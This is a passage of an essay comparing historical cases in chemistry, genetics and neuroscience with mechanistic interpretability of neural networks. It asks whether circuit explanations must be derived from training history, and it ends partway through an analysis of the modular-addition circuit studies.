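When Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869, nobody had discovered the electron. He arranged the sixty or so known elements mainly by atomic weight and found that elements with similar chemistry recurred at regular intervals. Where an element seemed to be missing from the pattern, he left a gap and predicted the element's properties from its neighbours. One gap lay between silicon, with an atomic weight of about 28, and tin, with about 118. The midpoint is 73, and Mendeleev predicted 72 for the missing element, which he called eka-silicon.

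Chemists found three of Mendeleev's predicted elements within about fifteen years: gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium, which he had called eka-silicon, in 1886 (Blinder, 2011, *Filling the Gaps in Mendeleev's Periodic Table*). The teaching site Gamatrain compares his 1871 figures for eka-silicon with the measured values.

| Property | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.6 |
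| Density (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Density of the oxide (g/cm³) | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Boiling point of the chloride | Under 100 °C | 86 °C |

*Prediction and the Periodic Table*, a 2001 article by Eric Scerri and John Worrall, recounts how the discovery of gallium greatly raised confidence in Mendeleev's other predictions. The Royal Society awarded him its Davy Medal in 1882, before germanium, which he had also predicted, was discovered. Predictions were probably not the only reason, since Lothar Meyer shared the medal for a similar system and had made no comparable forecasts. The table also organised what chemists already knew about dozens of elements.

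Mendeleev's predictions were less successful further from the known elements. He later proposed two elements lighter than hydrogen, neither of which exists. One was supposed to make up the ether that physicists then thought carried light. Eka-silicon had well-studied neighbours above, below and to one side, whereas the two light elements lay beyond the table's edge. Chemists had good reason to trust the pattern where they had tested it, but not to extend it indefinitely.

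Jacobus van 't Hoff's work on carbon required even more inference, because nobody could see a molecule and some scientists still doubted that atoms existed. In 1874 he proposed that a carbon atom's four bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Joseph Le Bel independently reached a similar idea that year. One argument was that chemists had found only one version of dichloromethane, which has two hydrogen atoms and two chlorine atoms attached to one carbon. If the bonds pointed to the corners of a flat square, there should be two versions, with the chlorines either next to each other or opposite. A tetrahedral carbon allows only one, because every corner of a tetrahedron is next to every other.

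The tetrahedron also explained why some substances, such as lactic acid, come in two forms that rotate polarised light in opposite directions. Four different groups at its corners can be arranged in two ways that are mirror images of each other. Hermann Kolbe, an eminent chemist, ridiculed the theory as fantasy in 1877. But in 1913 William and Lawrence Bragg used X-rays to show that each carbon atom in diamond has four neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron. In 1935 chemists confirmed van 't Hoff's prediction of mirror-image forms for a family of molecules called allenes. Chemists had already relied on the tetrahedron for decades when quantum mechanics arrived in the mid-1920s.

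### Can physicists derive a molecule's shape?

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws needed for "the whole of chemistry" were "completely known", but that applying them exactly led to equations too complicated to solve. Interpretability researchers began in a similar position, since they could read every weight in a network without understanding how it worked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that it may be hard, and sometimes infeasible, to build an account of a network's smallest parts up into a higher-level one.

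Chemists and philosophers still disagree about whether quantum mechanics implies that molecules have shapes. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen, but ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at about -24 °C. The full quantum equation for an isolated molecule depends only on its particles and their charges and masses, so it is the same for both.

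Chemists usually calculate shapes with an approximation that Max Born and Robert Oppenheimer published in 1927. Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons and move much more slowly, so the calculation holds them still at chosen positions $R$ and solves for the electrons:

$$H_{\text{el}}(R)\,\psi = E(R)\,\psi$$

Here $H_{\text{el}}$ represents the electrons' energy of motion and the electrical forces, and $\psi$ describes the state of the electrons. Repeating the calculation for other positions of the nuclei shows how the energy $E(R)$ varies with their arrangement. A stable molecule corresponds to a dip in $E(R)$, where any small movement of the nuclei would raise the energy. Ethanol and dimethyl ether correspond to two different dips.

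From the 1970s the chemist R. G. Woolley argued that this procedure assumes the molecule's shape instead of deriving it. In the exact energy states of an isolated molecule, the nuclei have no fixed positions and identical nuclei are interchangeable, so nothing corresponds to the structure chemists draw. The philosopher Robin Hendry has used such arguments to suggest that structure is emergent, and that a whole molecule can affect how its parts behave. Scerri is sceptical of that further step. One reply to Woolley is that real molecules are never isolated, and constant disturbance from their surroundings gives them definite shapes. How fully this solves the problem depends partly on unsettled questions about measurement in quantum mechanics.

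Chemists still use molecular shapes to design drugs, and nobody doubts that ethanol and dimethyl ether have different structures. If trust depended on an uncontested derivation, chemists would have to suspend judgement about some of the best-supported claims in science. Woolley's argument also applies to theories of learning. If a theorist assumes that a network has a copying head of a certain form and then calculates how training adjusts it, they haven't derived the head from the architecture, data, loss and update rule.

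### What atomic number corrected

The lower-level theory did correct the periodic table. Iodine behaves like chlorine and bromine, so Mendeleev placed it in their column, after tellurium. But tellurium had the higher measured atomic weight, so the two elements were out of order by weight. Mendeleev decided the measurement must be wrong, but better measurements kept giving the same result.

In 1913 Henry Moseley fired electrons at samples of different elements and measured the X-rays they gave off. The frequency $\nu$ of the strongest X-rays followed a simple rule,

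$$\sqrt{\nu} \propto Z - 1$$

where $Z$ is a whole number that rises by one from each element to the next. This is the atomic number, which is the number of positive charges in the nucleus. It puts each of these pairs in the order that fits their chemistry, although atomic weight reverses them.

| Elements | Atomic numbers | Atomic weights |
|---|---|---|
| Argon, potassium | 18, 19 | 39.95, 39.10 |
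| Cobalt, nickel | 27, 28 | 58.93, 58.69 |
| Tellurium, iodine | 52, 53 | 127.60, 126.90 |

Atomic weight usually rises with atomic number, which is why Mendeleev's ordering by weight had worked so well. But weight also depends on the neutrons in the nucleus, which have little effect on an element's chemistry. In Woodward's terms, once we know the charge of the nucleus, its weight is nearly irrelevant to how the element reacts. Counting by charge also allowed Moseley to identify gaps at 43, 61 and 75, whereas atomic weights had never shown how many elements should lie between two known ones.

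Chemists had already placed tellurium before iodine because of how the two react. Moseley's work showed that their ordering principle was wrong, as was Mendeleev's explanation for the exception. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom helped Moseley interpret his results, but the correction came from measuring atoms more closely, over a decade before anyone had the theory Dirac described. The episode therefore supports looking for lower-level evidence much more than it supports withholding trust in the periodic table until chemists could derive it.

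### Mendel's peas

In 1866 Gregor Mendel reported that when he bred from hybrids of round and wrinkled peas, he got 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. He explained this by supposing that each plant carries two factors for seed shape and passes on one at random. A seed is wrinkled only if it gets the wrinkled factor from both the pollen and the egg, which has a chance of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$. Biologists now call the factors versions of a gene.

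The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1984 that explanations like this don't need molecular detail. One of his examples was the independent inheritance of genes on different chromosomes. When an organism makes sperm or eggs, its chromosomes line up in pairs, and one member of each pair goes to each new cell. Kitcher pointed out that anything that paired and separated in this way would produce the same pattern, whatever it was made of and whatever forces moved it. A molecule-by-molecule account would obscure what all the cases have in common. Sober places this argument in the tradition of Putnam and Fodor. Kitcher still thought molecular biology was useful, since it could explain how genes are copied and how they mutate, which classical genetics had taken for granted.

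Kenneth Waters replied in 1990 that Kitcher had underestimated the connection. Classical geneticists explained differences between organisms by differences between their genes, and molecular biologists can often say what those genetic differences are. He thought this improved the classical explanations as well as adding new ones. For example, researchers reported the same year that in Mendel's peas, the wrinkled version of the gene for seed shape contains about 800 extra units of DNA, which disable an enzyme that helps make starch. The seeds hold more sugar and take up more water, so they shrivel as they dry.

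Waters is right that this tells us more about why the peas wrinkle, but the 3 to 1 ratio doesn't depend on the particular fault in the DNA. Any other fault that disabled the enzyme and was inherited in the same way would produce the same ratio. The DNA sequence is conditionally irrelevant to the ratio but relevant to what happens inside the seed, so Kitcher and Waters can both be right, because they are explaining different things.

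David Hull raised another difficulty in 1972, that the same molecular mechanism can produce different traits in different circumstances. Lugg answers that including more of the surroundings in the description of the mechanism may remove the ambiguity. An attention head's effect also depends on the parts around it, so a description of the head alone may be too narrow.

Closer study of chromosomes and DNA showed where the classical picture failed. Mendel had concluded that different traits are inherited independently, but in 1905 breeders found traits in sweet peas that tended to be inherited together. Geneticists later explained this by the genes' positions on the same chromosome. Many of them then pictured genes as indivisible beads on a string, but in the 1950s Seymour Benzer used a virus that infects bacteria to show that chromosomes can exchange pieces within a gene. Crosses in moulds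 and yeast also produced families of four spores in which one version of a gene appeared three times instead of twice, and molecular biologists explained this by how cells repair broken DNA.

Most of these anomalies first appeared in breeding experiments. Even Benzer made his discovery by crossing viruses, though the structure of DNA had suggested what to look for. So geneticists could find errors in classical genetics using its own methods, and the lower-level theory helped them explain those errors and predict where else they would occur. Similarly, a researcher can test a model on new text, discover that a circuit explanation fails, and then look inside the network for the reason.

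### Parts and origins

These cases are strong evidence that explanations don't generally have to be derived from a lower-level theory to be trusted, but they are less relevant to training history than they seem. Electrons and nuclei are the parts of a molecule, and their state at a given moment determines its properties at that moment. Sober includes this relation in his definition of reductionism and distinguishes it from explaining a later state by an earlier one. A network's parts are its weights and activations, so deriving a circuit from the weights would be closer to reducing chemistry to physics. Training happens earlier, so deriving the circuit from training would explain its origin. Similarly, Moseley's X-rays correspond to measurements inside the finished network, not to training checkpoints.

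In chemistry, the counterpart of training is the process that made the elements. In 1957, almost ninety years after Mendeleev's table, physicists published a detailed account of how stars make most of them. Nobody had thought that chemists needed such an account before they could accept the table.

Argon shows how explaining something by its parts differs from explaining it by its history. Argon on Earth weighs more than potassium because most of its atoms have 22 neutrons, while most potassium atoms have 20. Earth has so much of this heavy argon because radioactive potassium in rocks has been decaying into it for billions of years. A chemist can weigh a flask of argon without knowing this history, but she would be wrong to assume that argon weighs the same everywhere. The Sun's argon is mostly a lighter kind with 18 neutrons, so it weighs less than potassium. The history matters when she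 generalises from her flask to argon elsewhere, much as random seeds matter when a researcher generalises from one network to others trained by the same recipe.

The comparison is too favourable to the own-terms view in one respect. Argon atoms with the same number of neutrons are interchangeable, however they formed, and chemists can test as many as they like. But networks that fit the same circuit explanation may differ in many ways that the explanation leaves out, and training may have caused some of these differences.

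Researchers can test whether those differences matter by collecting networks that fit the same explanation but have different training histories, then comparing how they behave on unfamiliar inputs. If the networks agree, the explanation may be detailed enough for those inputs. If they disagree, it has left out something important. Some of the parenthesis classifiers disagreed in this way despite their near-perfect scores on familiar strings.

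## Must a brain be explained from its parts or from how it learns?

Brains have working parts and, like trained networks, a history of learning. Some philosophers think an explanation of how nerve cells behave has to go down to their molecules, while some neuroscientists think the best hope of understanding a brain is to study how it learns. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley produced one of the most successful models in neuroscience without either kind of account.

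### Hodgkin and Huxley's equations

A nerve cell signals by sending brief spikes in its membrane voltage, called action potentials, along a fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, modelled these spikes in a giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is wide enough to hold an electrode. Sodium ions flowing in push the voltage up, and potassium ions flowing out bring it back down. The process is hard to study because the voltage affects how easily ions cross the membrane, and the ions that cross change the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage steady and measure the current at each voltage.

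They divided the total current $I$ into four parts:

$$I = C\frac{dV}{dt} + \bar{g}_K n^4 (V - V_K) + \bar{g}_{Na} m^3 h (V - V_{Na}) + \bar{g}_l (V - V_l)$$

The first is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are the currents of potassium, sodium and other ions. Each $\bar{g}$ is a maximum conductance, which measures how easily an ion can cross. The terms in brackets give the force driving each ion, which falls to zero at a particular voltage, such as $V_K$ for potassium. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ range from 0 to 1 and set how much of the maximum conductance is available. Each follows an equation like

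$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha_n (1 - n) - \beta_n n$$

where the rates $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$ depend only on the voltage.

Hodgkin and Huxley saw little hope of calculating the conductances from first principles, so they looked for simple equations that fitted the voltage-clamp records. Potassium conductance rises slowly at first when the voltage changes, but falls without delay when the voltage returns to rest. Making the conductance proportional to the fourth power of a variable $n$ reproduces both behaviors. If $n$ rises as $1 - e^{-t}$, it reaches 0.18 at $t = 0.2$, when $n^4$ is only about 0.001. If $n$ falls as $e^{-t}$, then $n^4$ falls as $e^{-4t}$, with no delay. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the complication.

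They then used the same equations, without adjusting them, to calculate what an unclamped fibre would do. To find the speed of a travelling spike, they guessed a speed and calculated the voltage step by step. The voltage returned to its resting value only if the guess was right, and otherwise headed towards infinity. This method gave a speed of 18.8 metres per second, compared with the 21.2 they measured in the fibre. The equations also predicted roughly the right shape for the spike and the short period afterwards when the fibre cannot fire again, but they overestimated how much potassium the fibre exchanges with its surroundings during each spike.

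Hodgkin and Huxley noted that the fourth power could mean that potassium crosses the membrane where four charged particles have moved into the right position. But they warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this interpretation, because very different equations would probably have worked as well. Their experiments did rule out one detailed mechanism, in which a charged molecule carries each sodium ion across, because they did not find the outward current it would have produced. They also considered it established that permeability changes like those they had measured were "a sufficient explanation" of the effects they had calculated.

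### Did the equations explain the spike?

The philosopher Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, argues that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations alone do not explain the action potential. He compares them to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicts where the planets will appear but does not explain why they move. In his view, researchers could explain the action potential only once they had discovered the membrane channels that let ions through and how those channels open and close. Until then, the equations and what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about ions were a sketch with a gap in it. Craver thinks filling such gaps is useful because someone who knows why a pattern holds can say when it will fail. For example, setting the sodium conductance to zero in the equations makes the action potential disappear, but explaining why pufferfish poison has this effect requires knowing about the channels.

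In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver made this a general requirement, arguing in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains something only if its elements plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism.

Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, replies that Hodgkin and Huxley left out the molecular details because their explanation did not need them. The equations make sense if the membrane contains a great many independent gates, each either open or closed, with a probability of being open that depends on the voltage. If there are 10,000 gates and each has a 20 per cent chance of being open, about 2,000 will be open at any moment, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than about 80. The total conductance is therefore smooth and predictable even though each gate behaves randomly, and it does not depend on which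 gates are open or what they are made of.

Biologists confirmed this picture before they knew what the channels looked like. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann developed a way to record the current through a single channel. Levy describes recordings from 1980 in which single sodium channels switched on and off in steps, and the sum of several hundred recordings resembled the current across a whole membrane. Researchers determined the detailed structure of a potassium channel only in 1998. Potassium channels have four similar subunits, as expected from the fourth power, but the subunits twist open instead of moving from one side of the membrane to the other.

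Other philosophers defend the model in different ways. Levy and Bechtel, in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*, argue that the pattern of connections in a mechanism can sometimes explain its behaviour without details of the parts. Marcel Weber emphasises the physical laws in the model, such as Ohm's law. Craver responds to Weber in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, defending Hodgkin and Huxley's own caution about the model.

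Levy seems right that the model explains how the many gates together produce a spike, and Craver is right that it doesn't explain how a gate works. They disagree about what the equations explain, but both accept that the equations predict the spike. Neither suggests that anyone should have doubted these predictions until biologists knew the structure of the channels, let alone how the squid's nerve fibre had developed.

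### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr, working with Tomaso Poggio, gave neuroscientists a way to separate the questions in disputes like this. He distinguished the problem a system solves, the steps it takes to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. The circuit in GPT-2 that chooses between "Mary" and "John" illustrates all three.

| Level | Question | Answer for GPT-2 |
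|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Which name should come next |
| Algorithmic | What steps does it take? | Find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | 26 attention heads and their weights |

An answer at one level is compatible with several answers at the next. For example, two algorithms for XOR both fitted the same small network. Marr thought that studying neurons alone would not explain vision, just as studying feathers without aerodynamics would not explain how birds fly.

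A circuit explanation usually connects the lower two of Marr's three levels by saying which parts carry out which steps. None of the three levels includes training history. In 2012 Poggio proposed adding learning and evolution as further levels at which to understand a system. That is a weaker claim than saying an account of the system's algorithm can't be trusted without them.

### A worm and a microprocessor

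The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and in 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of nearly all the connections between them. The map showed where neurons touch, but not how strong each connection is or, in many cases, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, so it could not by itself explain how the worm behaves. In 2023 researchers at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that signals often spread differently from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no direct connection to.

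The map was much more useful when combined with experiments. Even before its publication, Martin Chalfie and colleagues had used it to choose which neurons to kill with a laser, and had worked out the circuit that makes the worm back away from a touch on the head. They did this without a theory of how the circuit had formed.

More complete data would not necessarily have helped. Jonas and Kording tried to show this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip at every level, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against how it actually works. They had a perfect map of its 3,510 transistors and could record all of them as the chip started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

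| Method | What it suggested | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | The chip has several types of transistor | It has only one physical type |
| Removing transistors one at a time | Some transistors are specific to a single game | They perform simple operations that have nothing to do with a particular game |
| Comparing activity with the screen | Some transistors respond to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
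| Comparing transistors in pairs | Transistors act almost independently | Many of them act in a coordinated way |
| Averaging activity by region | Each region has its own rhythms, as in a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past to predict another's activity | In Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds the results of arithmetic) does not affect the other registers | It does |
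| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | These signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

The removal experiment most resembles ablation. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, so a careless researcher might conclude that one of these transistors is specific to Donkey Kong.

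Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a whole game is a poor test because it uses so many operations. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, they might have learned more by removing transistors. The GPT-2 study partly avoided this problem by using only one kind of sentence, but the warning still applies to anyone who finds a head that matters for one task and names it after that task.

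The chip was never trained, so a missing training history can't explain why these methods failed. Engineers may understand the chip because people designed it, and its design could count as a kind of history. Knowing the design would certainly help a researcher guess that some group of transistors adds binary digits, but she could check the guess without it. A one-bit adder takes two digits and a carry from the previous column, so she would have only eight combinations to try.

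### Explaining a network by its recipe

Kording has also argued for studying how networks learn instead of what they have learned. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand this code and can teach it to students. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain in comparable terms how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, we understand networks best through their architecture, loss function and learning rule, and that neuroscientists should look for their equivalents in brains.

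Their main reason is that much of what a network learns may be impossible to compress. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can avoid losing by following three rules. No one has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and each additional rule seems to leave a great deal to learn. Recognising objects is similar because the world is full of arbitrary facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. A network that has learned such facts must store them, and a short description will leave most of them out.

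Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description, like the temperature and pressure of a gas. Lillicrap and Kording doubt the comparison works, because gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and may carry traces of experiences going back to birth. Lillicrap and Kording would accept a middle-level description if it let someone write a powerful network without training it. No circuit explanation of a language model comes close to meeting that standard.

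Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had already suggested in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that brains optimise cost functions, and that these functions differ between regions and change as an animal develops. Later in 2019, Blake Richards, Lillicrap, Kording and many colleagues organised the approach around objectives, learning rules and architectures in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*.

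Lillicrap and Kording's argument is the closest precedent in neuroscience for the derivation requirement, but it is weaker. They predict where understanding is likely to come from, and they concede that researchers may one day understand a trained network directly. They do not say that anyone should distrust a well-tested account of part of a network until it follows from the recipe. They also argue that a learning rule is more useful than a set of weights because it lets people build new networks, but someone deciding whether to release an existing model needs to know about the weights.

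### What the recipe leaves out

Training turns a recipe into a particular set of weights $\theta$, which one can write as

$$\theta = T(A, L, R, D, s)$$

where $A$ is the architecture, $L$ the loss, $R$ the learning rule, $D$ the data and $s$ the seed. An explanation that mentions only the first three covers every network that could result from them. It may explain what such networks tend to do, but different data or a different seed can produce a network that generalises differently, as happened with Saphra's text classifiers.

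Specifying the exact training data and random seed as well determines the weights, apart from small differences caused by hardware. But in general the only known way to find those weights is to run the training, which produces the same millions of numbers that needed explaining. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which we know every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and everything the network experienced in training. It still leaves open what it would mean to understand them.

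Examining a trained network can reveal a method that would be hard to guess from how it was trained. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Nuno Goncalves and Andrew Welchman trained to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. To do this, the network has to determine which points in the two images belong to the same object. Goncalves and Welchman traced the weights and found that the network relied mainly on negative ones, which suppressed incorrect matches, a less obvious method than looking for correct matches.

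Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example closer to safety. OpenAI trained its image model CLIP to match pictures with text from the internet. If someone stuck a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP would classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this, but researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. The way CLIP was trained helps explain why such neurons would be useful, since words in a picture often resemble its caption, but the evidence that they existed came from examining the trained model.

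A further problem with brains is that nobody knows their training recipe. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well. So several candidates can fit when researchers try to infer a recipe from the brain, just as when they try to infer a circuit from behaviour.

### What carries over to artificial networks

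An artificial network is easier than a brain to explain by how it learned, because its developer knows how it was trained. It is also easier to explain from its parts. Hodgkin and Huxley could not observe individual ion channels, and the map of the worm's nervous system lacked the strengths of its connections. In an artificial network, researchers know the strength and sign of every connection and can change any of them. For this reason, Lillicrap and Kording themselves say that understanding a trained image classifier must be far easier than understanding a brain.

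Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression does not depend on access, so it still counts against a short explanation of a whole language model. It counts less against an account of one behaviour. They accept that good models are possible where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we move our heads. Choosing between two names may also be simple enough, although the circuit found for it was incomplete. Recognising a dangerous chemistry question probably draws on much more of what the model has learned, so a circuit of similar size would presumably leave out more.

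### Should interpretability start from the top?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott draw a different lesson from complexity in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and that few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. They doubt that anyone can reduce a model that takes up terabytes to an explanation a person could hold in mind. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

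Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with examples from the field, including a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task, and these performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons, such as a pattern associated with honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. They note that models often behave much the same when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that how the parts are organised matters more than any single part.

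Their proposal does not support the derivation requirement, since researchers find and alter these patterns in finished models. They also exaggerate how low-level circuit research is. One attention head in GPT-2 small has almost 200,000 weights, and the indirect-object explanation describes what whole heads do without accounting for each weight. This makes it more like Hodgkin and Huxley's equations than a molecule-by-molecule account of the weather. Researchers can test it by patching the heads, and can check whether changing the details it omits affects the model's answer. Kästner and Crook similarly recommend the methods of the life sciences, in which researchers divide a system into functional parts, locate them and test how they work together.

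Models survive the loss of a layer, which is a good reason to distrust explanations that rest on a single part. But GPT-2's backup heads show that redundancy can have a structure that researchers can discover. Interpretability's poor record also doesn't show that circuits are untestable, because researchers found two of the failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott list through simple checks on trained models. Maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier barely changed when researchers randomised some of its layers, and a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to other kinds in a new dataset.

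Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer, but it also applies to their own approach. A single pattern for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit, so it may miss at least as many exceptions. A researcher could compare the two by using each to predict when a model will lie, on prompts not used to find either.

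## What does the best-understood circuit, modular addition, show?

Few neural circuits have had both their finished weights and their training studied closely. The main exception is the circuit that small networks learn for modular addition. Since 2023, researchers have read an algorithm from the weights, followed it as it formed, derived parts of it mathematically and argued about whether they had described it correctly. We can therefore ask which kind of work exposed mistakes in their descriptions.

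### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 3 + 5 is 1 because dividing 8 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. The network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by the modulus.

It can do this with trigonometry. Put each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi k a/p$, where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. With $k = 1$ the numbers go round in order, and with $k = 2$ each is two places on from the last. The network encodes the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using identities such as

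$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

to get the sine and cosine for $a + b$. Going past the top of the circle causes no trouble, because 8 and 1 have the same angle. Each possible answer $c$ then gets the score

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k (a + b - c)}{p}\right)$$

These are the scores for 3 + 5 with a modulus of 7.

| Answer $c$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
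| 0 | 0.62 | -0.22 | -0.90 | -0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | -0.22 | -0.90 | -0.5 |
| 3 | -0.22 | -0.90 | 0.62 | -0.5 |
| 4 | -0.90 | 0.62 | -0.22 | -0.5 |
| 5 | -0.90 | 0.62 | -0.22 | -0.5 |
| 6 | -0.22 | -0.90 | 0.62 | -0.5 |

Any single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only by a narrow margin. With $k = 1$ alone, the answers 0 and 2 each score 0.62, while the right answer scores 1. Adding the other frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at the others.

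### Reading the circuit, then watching it form

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

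Nanda and colleagues analysed the finished network with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a pattern contains each frequency. A modulus of 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies, but the network relied on only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while keeping only those five improved it, cutting the loss by 70 per cent. As in the small example, a wrong answer's high score at one frequency is offset by low scores at others. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but -0.990 at frequency 35.

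They worked this out first and only then used it to study training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden jump in ability. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its scores keep only the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when only those five are removed from the scores.

| Epochs | Phase | What happened |
|---|---|---|
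| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss fell, and removing the key frequencies did no harm |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Training and test loss stayed flat, but removing the key frequencies did more and more harm |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | The weights shrank sharply, and test loss suddenly fell |

These measures depended on already knowing the circuit. Nobody could have calculated the restricted loss at epoch 3,000 without knowing which frequencies the network would end up using, and training with four other seeds produced different sets of three or four frequencies. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies in turn, but it still assumes that frequencies are what to look for. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

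The checkpoints showed how grokking happens, but they added less to the evidence for the algorithm itself. Someone who expected the circuit to form when the ability appeared, around epoch 10,000, would have found most of it already in place and could have wrongly counted that against the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues also could not have predicted when the jump in ability would come.

Modular addition is a favourable case for the own-terms view because anyone can run the network on all 12,769 inputs. That leaves no unfamiliar input on which leftover structure might determine the output, as may have happened with the parenthesis classifiers. The order of discovery also doesn't settle what justifies belief. A defender of the derivation requirement could say that Nanda and colleagues had found a promising hypothesis, and that trust should have waited for the theory that arrived within the year.

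### Deriving the frequencies

Other weights could also give the right sums, so why does training produce waves? Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, set out to explain what Nanda and colleagues had found. They started from the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and the score of the best wrong one, on whichever input has the smallest gap:

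$$\min_{a,\,b}\left[f(a + b) - \max_{c \neq a + b} f(c)\right]$$

Here $f(c)$ is the network's score for the answer $c$, and $a + b$ stands for the remainder. Larger weights give larger scores, so the comparison is between networks whose weights have the same total size. By an earlier theorem, the network with the lowest possible loss approaches the largest possible margin as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero. Morwani and colleagues therefore worked out which weights give the largest margin.

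They calculated how much each neuron adds to the gap, averaged over all inputs and wrong answers. The amount is proportional to

$$\sum_{j \neq 0} \hat{u}(j)\,\hat{v}(j)\,\hat{w}(-j)$$

where $\hat{u}$, $\hat{v}$ and $\hat{w}$ measure how strongly each frequency appears in the neuron's weights for the first input, the second input and the output. Since the three are multiplied together, it pays to concentrate. A neuron that divides the same amount of weight equally between two frequencies adds about 29 per cent less. In the best network, then, every neuron uses a single frequency. All the wrong answers also have to score equally badly, as they do in the table for modulus 7, and this takes every available frequency.

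The proof makes assumptions that Nanda's network mostly fails to meet.

| | Theorem, for modulus 113 | Nanda and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One hidden layer, no attention, no constant terms | One-layer transformer with attention |
| What a neuron does to its input | Squares it | Sets it to zero if it is negative (ReLU) |
| How numbers enter | A separate input for each number | Learned lists of 128 values |
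| Neurons | At least 448 | 512 |
| Training data | Every pair | 30 per cent of pairs |
| Penalty on weights | Vanishingly small, using a special measure of size, the $L_{2,3}$ norm | Substantial ordinary weight decay |
| End of training | The best possible weights | Wherever 40,000 epochs led |
| Frequencies used | All 56 | 5 |

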